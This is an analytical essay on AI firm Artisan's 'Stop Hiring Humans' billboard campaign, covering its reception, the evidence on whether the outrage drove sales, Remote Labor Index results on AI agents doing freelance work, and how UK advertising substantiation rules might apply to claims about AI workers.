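Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, a British entrepreneur, founded Artisan in 2023. Its first product, "Ava", is an AI version of a business development representative (BDR), a junior salesperson who finds and contacts possible customers. According to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*, the company first tried mild slogans such as "Upskill with AI", which attracted little attention. In October 2024 it began putting "Stop Hiring Humans" on billboards and bus shelters around San Francisco. On other posters, it said that Artisans, its name for its AI workers,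 "won't complain about work-life balance" and would never turn up with a hangover. It described them on one poster as "excited to work 70+ hours a week" and promised on another that their Zoom cameras would never "not be working".

Many of the posters showed Ava as a woman. Carmichael-Jack defended this in an interview quoted in PetaPixel's *Billboards Around San Francisco Urge You to ‘Stop Hiring Humans’*, saying that working with Ava felt more like working with a human than with software, "so it makes sense for us to humanize her".

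Landymore's *Humans Alarmed at AI Company's "Stop Hiring Humans" Billboards* describes angry Reddit threads and a bus-stop poster that somebody smashed and tore down. A photograph of a bedraggled-looking man beside one of the signs caused particular anger, in a city with many homeless people. Artisan also received death threats. Reports put the number at hundreds and later at thousands, but the figures appear to come from the company itself.

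The campaign then reached London. BusinessCloud, a British business news site, reports that a poster at Old Street station said Artisans don't "spend half of the year on holiday" or "'WFH' from Ibiza". BusinessCloud quotes several angry LinkedIn posts but mentions no complaint to the ASA.

In 2026 Artisan expanded the campaign again. IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Campaign Returns to San Francisco* reports that an aircraft towed the slogan over San Francisco on 29 April. Posters also went up in New York, including Times Square. US Senator Bernie Sanders asked on X how displaced workers would survive without jobs or income.

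A complaint in May was about one artist's copyright, whereas the earlier complaints were about how the ads treated workers in general. The cartoonist KC Green drew the well-known "This is fine" comic, in which a dog calmly drinks coffee in a burning room. According to InsideHook's *The Artist Who Created the “This Is Fine” Dog Is Furious*, the writer Daniel Radosh noticed a subway ad for Artisan that copied the comic without Green's permission. The OECD's *AI Startup Accused of Stealing Artist's Work for Ad Campaign*, an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, adds that Green was seeking legal action.

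Artisan retired the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans" in August 2026 and announced that it was hiring its first human business development representative (BDR). Its next campaign used the slogan "Be More Human", according to Spot and Web's *Dopo “Stop Hiring Humans”, Artisan cambia rotta* (2026).

### Whether the outrage sold the software

In Startups Magazine's *Clickbait “stop hiring humans” marketing campaign made Artisan go viral*, Carmichael-Jack says "The goal of the campaign was always to rage bait", meaning to make people angry enough to respond. He also says that October and November were Artisan's best months ever, "bringing in over $2M in new ARR". ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is what a company's current subscriptions would bring in over a year, so Artisan did not necessarily receive $2 million in those two months.

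Even if the figure is accurate, it cannot show that the outrage caused the sales. Carmichael-Jack does not say how much new business Artisan had won in the months before, or what it would have won without the posters. A young company in a fast-growing market can have its best month ever without changing its advertising. Artisan was also promoting itself in other ways at the time, such as sponsoring a booth at a technology event run by TechCrunch.

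The timing also raises doubt about whether outrage explains the sales. Some of the outrage had begun by November, but PetaPixel and Landymore reported on it in December, after the sales. The posters might also have worked simply because buyers saw them, in which case a less offensive design in the same places might have sold as much.

Sales figures also leave out the customers a campaign drives away. Vasco Vaz Rodrigues, who worked at a fraud-prevention company, wrote that he had been looking for a tool to automate sales outreach that week but would not choose Artisan's after seeing the London posters.

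Some of the other figures are weaker still. Carmichael-Jack estimated that 70% of the new people he met in San Francisco had heard of Artisan, up from about 5%. BusinessCloud later quoted an advertising salesman's LinkedIn post that presented this estimate as a fact about the whole city: "Brand recognition surged from 5% to 70% in San Francisco". The reported 197% growth in searches for the brand is better evidence that the campaign made people curious, but some of those searches may have come from people who hated the posters.

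A more convincing test would put the posters in some cities but not in similar ones, then compare sales. To separate the effect of outrage from that of visibility, the company would also need to run a mild slogan in a third group of cities on the same budget. Artisan has published nothing like this. The campaign plausibly helped the company, since few start-ups become so well known so quickly, but nobody can say how much of the $2 million it brought in.

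### How provocation works as advertising

Carmichael-Jack told a reporter that "the biggest play" was the people who photographed and shared the posters, rather than those who saw them in the street. The company pays for a small number of conspicuous posters, people share pictures of them, and journalists report on the argument that follows. Readers then see the slogan without the company paying to show it to them.

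IBTimes UK reports that Artisan spent less than $50,000 on its Manhattan posters and claimed hundreds of millions of online impressions (appearances on somebody's screen) from the New York campaign. If there were 200 million, the company paid less than 25 cents per thousand. Artisan's founder puts the total spending on billboards in San Francisco and New York at $2 million in *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards* (Carmichael-Jack, 2026). At the billion impressions the company also claims, that works out at $2 per thousand. Most of those impressions presumably reached people who would never buy sales software.

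Critics help such a campaign because they usually have to repeat the slogan to explain what is wrong with it. Artisan encouraged them by posting a picture of its TechCrunch booth on Reddit with the caption "Hired humans telling you to stop hiring humans". The post received 35,000 upvotes before moderators found out that Artisan was behind it and removed it.

An advertiser risks less by angering people who were never going to be customers. Artisan sells to companies, and most of the people who felt threatened by its posters had no say in what software their employers bought. A supermarket that insulted shoppers the same way would be insulting its own customers. But some managers dislike seeing workers mocked, as Vaz Rodrigues did, and the staff who would have to work alongside Ava may have seen the posters too.

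A complaint to the advertising regulator, the ASA, can add to an ad's publicity because it can make headlines before anyone has assessed it. The advertiser loses little if the ASA tells it to withdraw the ad after the campaign has finished. Someone who objects to an ad but does not want to spread it can still complain privately, without posting a picture of it.

Narwhal Labs' reasons for choosing the line about raises are unknown, and none of this is evidence that it wanted to provoke anybody. Companies can cause offence by accident, as PeoplePerHour said it had with its "girl boss" poster.

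### Arguments for and against the slogans

The posters are hard to defend as satire, although the lines about Zoom cameras and Ibiza do sound like a parody of managers who grumble about people working from home. Satire normally makes fun of the attitude it imitates, and Artisan was trying to sell software to managers who might share that attitude. Carmichael-Jack himself says more simply that the slogan was "mostly just for attention". The need for attention in a crowded market explains why a company with 35 employees chose a shocking slogan, but it doesn't make the slogan acceptable.

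He gave a more substantial defence in May 2026, saying that the slogan referred to "a category of work" and not to the people who do it. He says BDRs send slightly altered versions of the same email hundreds of times a week, mostly get no reply, and leave after about 14 months on average, mainly because of burnout. He thinks software should do this work and people should make the phone calls, which he says is also how junior salespeople learn to sell. He adds that every customer he has watched had more people in its sales and marketing teams a year after adopting Ava.

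The defence is partly reasonable, since many people would gladly stop sending those emails. But it is hard to reconcile with another claim in the same essay, that one human BDR supported by Ava will outperform most companies' entire BDR teams. A company could then keep its team and contact far more customers, as Carmichael-Jack recommends, or keep one person and dismiss the rest. Its choice will depend partly on whether there are enough willing customers to justify the extra selling. His observation about growing teams is also weak evidence, because companies that buy sales software may be expanding anyway.

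The defence also fits only some of the posters. "Stop Hiring Humans" can be read as a remark about tedious tasks, but the lines about hangovers, holidays and work-life balance describe what employees are like rather than tasks such as sending emails.

The main objection is that the ads treat workers' ordinary demands as defects. An employer can fairly complain about someone coming to work hungover, but not about someone taking holidays or wanting time away from work. UK law gives most workers 5.6 weeks of paid holiday a year and limits the average working week to 48 hours unless they agree to work longer. A poster advertising a worker who is "excited" to do more than 70 hours makes the legal limit sound like a failing in everyone else. Critics cited by Business Today (2026) accused technology firms of making it seem normal to replace workers with bots. IBTimes UK quotes Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law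 professor at Emory University, saying such campaigns "force us to confront our attitudes towards human workers".

An advertiser could answer that machines don't get tired and that saying so insults nobody. Few people would object to a dishwasher ad that said the machine never needs a rest. Whether such a claim insults people depends largely on its wording. "Works all weekend" describes the product, but "won't complain about work-life balance" brings to mind people who do complain and suggests they are a nuisance. "Never asks for a raise" falls somewhere between the two. It is milder because asking is not a fault, but it still makes the reader think of an employee who asks. "One fixed price" would avoid that.

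Carmichael-Jack does not appear to hold the view his posters expressed. In his essay, he calls for a three- or four-day working week and a universal income generous enough that nobody has to take a job that "breaks them", and says that work "should take up less of a life". Most people who passed the posters would not have known that, and saw a company boasting that its workers would not complain about work-life balance.

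Artisan's posters put an uncomplaining AI worker next to a woman's face, the combination that would give complainants a plausible case under rule 4.9. Yet the criticisms in these press reports are about jobs, poverty and contempt for people in general, not sexism. This is some evidence that people can see a female AI "employee" and still take the joke to be about all staff. The evidence is limited because journalists quote only a few of the people who object, and the provocative slogan "Stop Hiring Humans" may have distracted critics from the picture.

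### Whether an AI agent can replace an employee

All these slogans depend on the product being able to do an employee's work. PetaPixel reports that Artisan went further in 2024, saying its sales agent worked with "no human input" and cost "96 percent less" than hiring a person for the same job. In his 2026 essay, Carmichael-Jack writes, "We don't automate the whole role." He says people still have to make the cold calls, because AI is not good at them and cannot legally make them.

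*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance work. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already completed them for pay. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including animation, architecture, data analysis and marketing. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

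The researchers gave each AI agent the client's written brief and any files it needed. Three human evaluators then compared each piece of the agent's work with the freelancer's. They judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and whether it met the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version. The majority decided. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that passed.

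In October 2025, the best of the six agents tested, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly with cheaper work. Nearly half of the agents' work was of poor quality, more than a third was incomplete, and 18% included corrupted or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did better at writing reports, editing audio, making logos and coding simple data visualisations.

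Those results are now badly out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports an automation rate of 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026. Its predecessor scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. The best result rose from one project in 40 to about two in five in 13 months, so the 2025 figure is poor evidence that a product on sale in late 2026 could not work.

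A high score still would not mean that an agent could do a job. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves clients, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. They also excluded tasks whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimisation. They warn that an agent that completed every project might still do worse than people at work they did not test.

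Every project also came with a brief and all the files the agent needed. An employee often has to work out what needs doing without a brief. An office administrator might notice that a supplier has sent the same invoice twice, remember that it happened last year, and know which colleague to ask.

Someone also has to check the agent's work. If a manager gave the best current model ten projects like those in the index, about four would be good enough to use, and the manager would have to find out which four. The evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgement, and they could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which an employer would not have.

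In other ways the automation rate may understate what AI can do for a business. An almost finished project doesn't count towards the rate, even if a person could correct it in ten minutes, although Mazeika and colleagues track partial progress with a separate score. Many of the projects involve design, video or 3D models, whereas a sales agent mostly writes emails, and the early agents were already better at text. Anthropic also reports results from AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, in which Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%.

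AI can also lead to job losses without automating anyone's whole job. If software takes over half the tasks of a ten-person team, the employer may be able to divide the rest among five people and lay off the other five. An ad for an AI "employee" could therefore mean that the software can do all of one person's work, or that it lets the employer pay fewer people. The advertiser would need different evidence for each claim.

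### What an advertiser would have to prove

The CAP Code bans ads that mislead people in ways that could affect their decisions. Before publishing an ad, the advertiser must hold documents that prove any claim that can be proved and that people are likely to regard as objective. A complainant does not have to show that the claim is false. If the ASA asks for evidence and the advertiser has none, or has evidence only for a slightly different claim, the ASA can treat the claim as misleading.

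The Code allows obvious exaggeration ("puffery") and other claims that the average consumer is unlikely to take literally, as long as they do not mislead people about anything that matters. For example, an advertiser needs no evidence to call its coffee "the best coffee in the universe", but does need evidence to say that it "contains 20% more caffeine".

The table below shows how these rules might apply if Artisan's claims and the line about raises appeared in UK ads. It is not based on any ruling about them.

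| Claim | How people would probably take it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop Hiring Humans" | As a provocation, not a fact | None for the words alone |
| "Excited to work 70+ hours a week" | As a joke about enthusiasm, but a factual claim that the software can run that long | Records of how long it runs reliably |
| Works with "no human input" | As a fact | Records of the product doing the advertised job unaided |
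| "Costs 96 percent less" than a person | As a fact | The full cost of each for the same work, including setting up the software and checking its output |
| "Never asks for a raise" | As a joke that is literally true, but possibly also as a promise about price | The pricing terms, if people would expect the price to stay the same |

General research on AI would not be enough to support the factual claims. A score on the Remote Labor Index measures how well one model did on a particular set of projects. A company selling an AI receptionist would need evidence of how well its own product answers calls and books appointments.

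Under the Code, a qualification may clarify a claim but must not contradict it, so small print could not correct a claim that was too broad. If a poster said that an agent did a salesperson's job with "no human input", a footnote explaining that people make the phone calls would contradict the headline. An advertiser could avoid the problem by making a narrower claim, for example that the software finds possible customers and writes the first email to each.

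The ASA and CAP give similar advice about environmental advertising. They contrast "hard-to-prove, absolute claims" with "safer, conditional claims" that good evidence supports. In 2025 the ASA rejected complaints about a Shell ad because, they explain, the ad balanced references to lower-carbon projects with clear information about the company's continuing investment in oil and gas. An ad for an AI agent could likewise say which parts of a job the agent does and which it leaves to people. The comparison is rough, because the ASA has far more experience of judging green claims.

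The phrase "AI employee" is harder to classify. It could be a figure of speech, like calling a sat-nav a co-pilot, or imply that the product does everything an employee in that role would do. A software buyer who has tried several agents would probably understand it as a marketing term. A small shop owner who has never used one might expect to be able to leave it in charge of the accounts. The rest of the ad would also matter a great deal, because "Meet your new AI employee" implies much less beside a list of three specific tasks than beside "Replace your whole office".

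The ASA is considering how consumers interpret claims about what AI can do, according to Adam Davison, its director of data science. He said this while discussing "new types of consumer products", so he may have been thinking more of chatbots and phone apps than of office software. He did not announce any new rule.

People's interpretations of AI advertisements may change quickly. When AI agents could complete only one freelance project in 40, many readers might have seen a poster claiming that software could do a designer's job as an obvious exaggeration. Now that the best model completes two in five, more of them may believe it. An advertiser who relied on the exception for puffery in 2025 could therefore need to give the ASA proof for the same words a year or two later, even though the product still fails more often than it succeeds.
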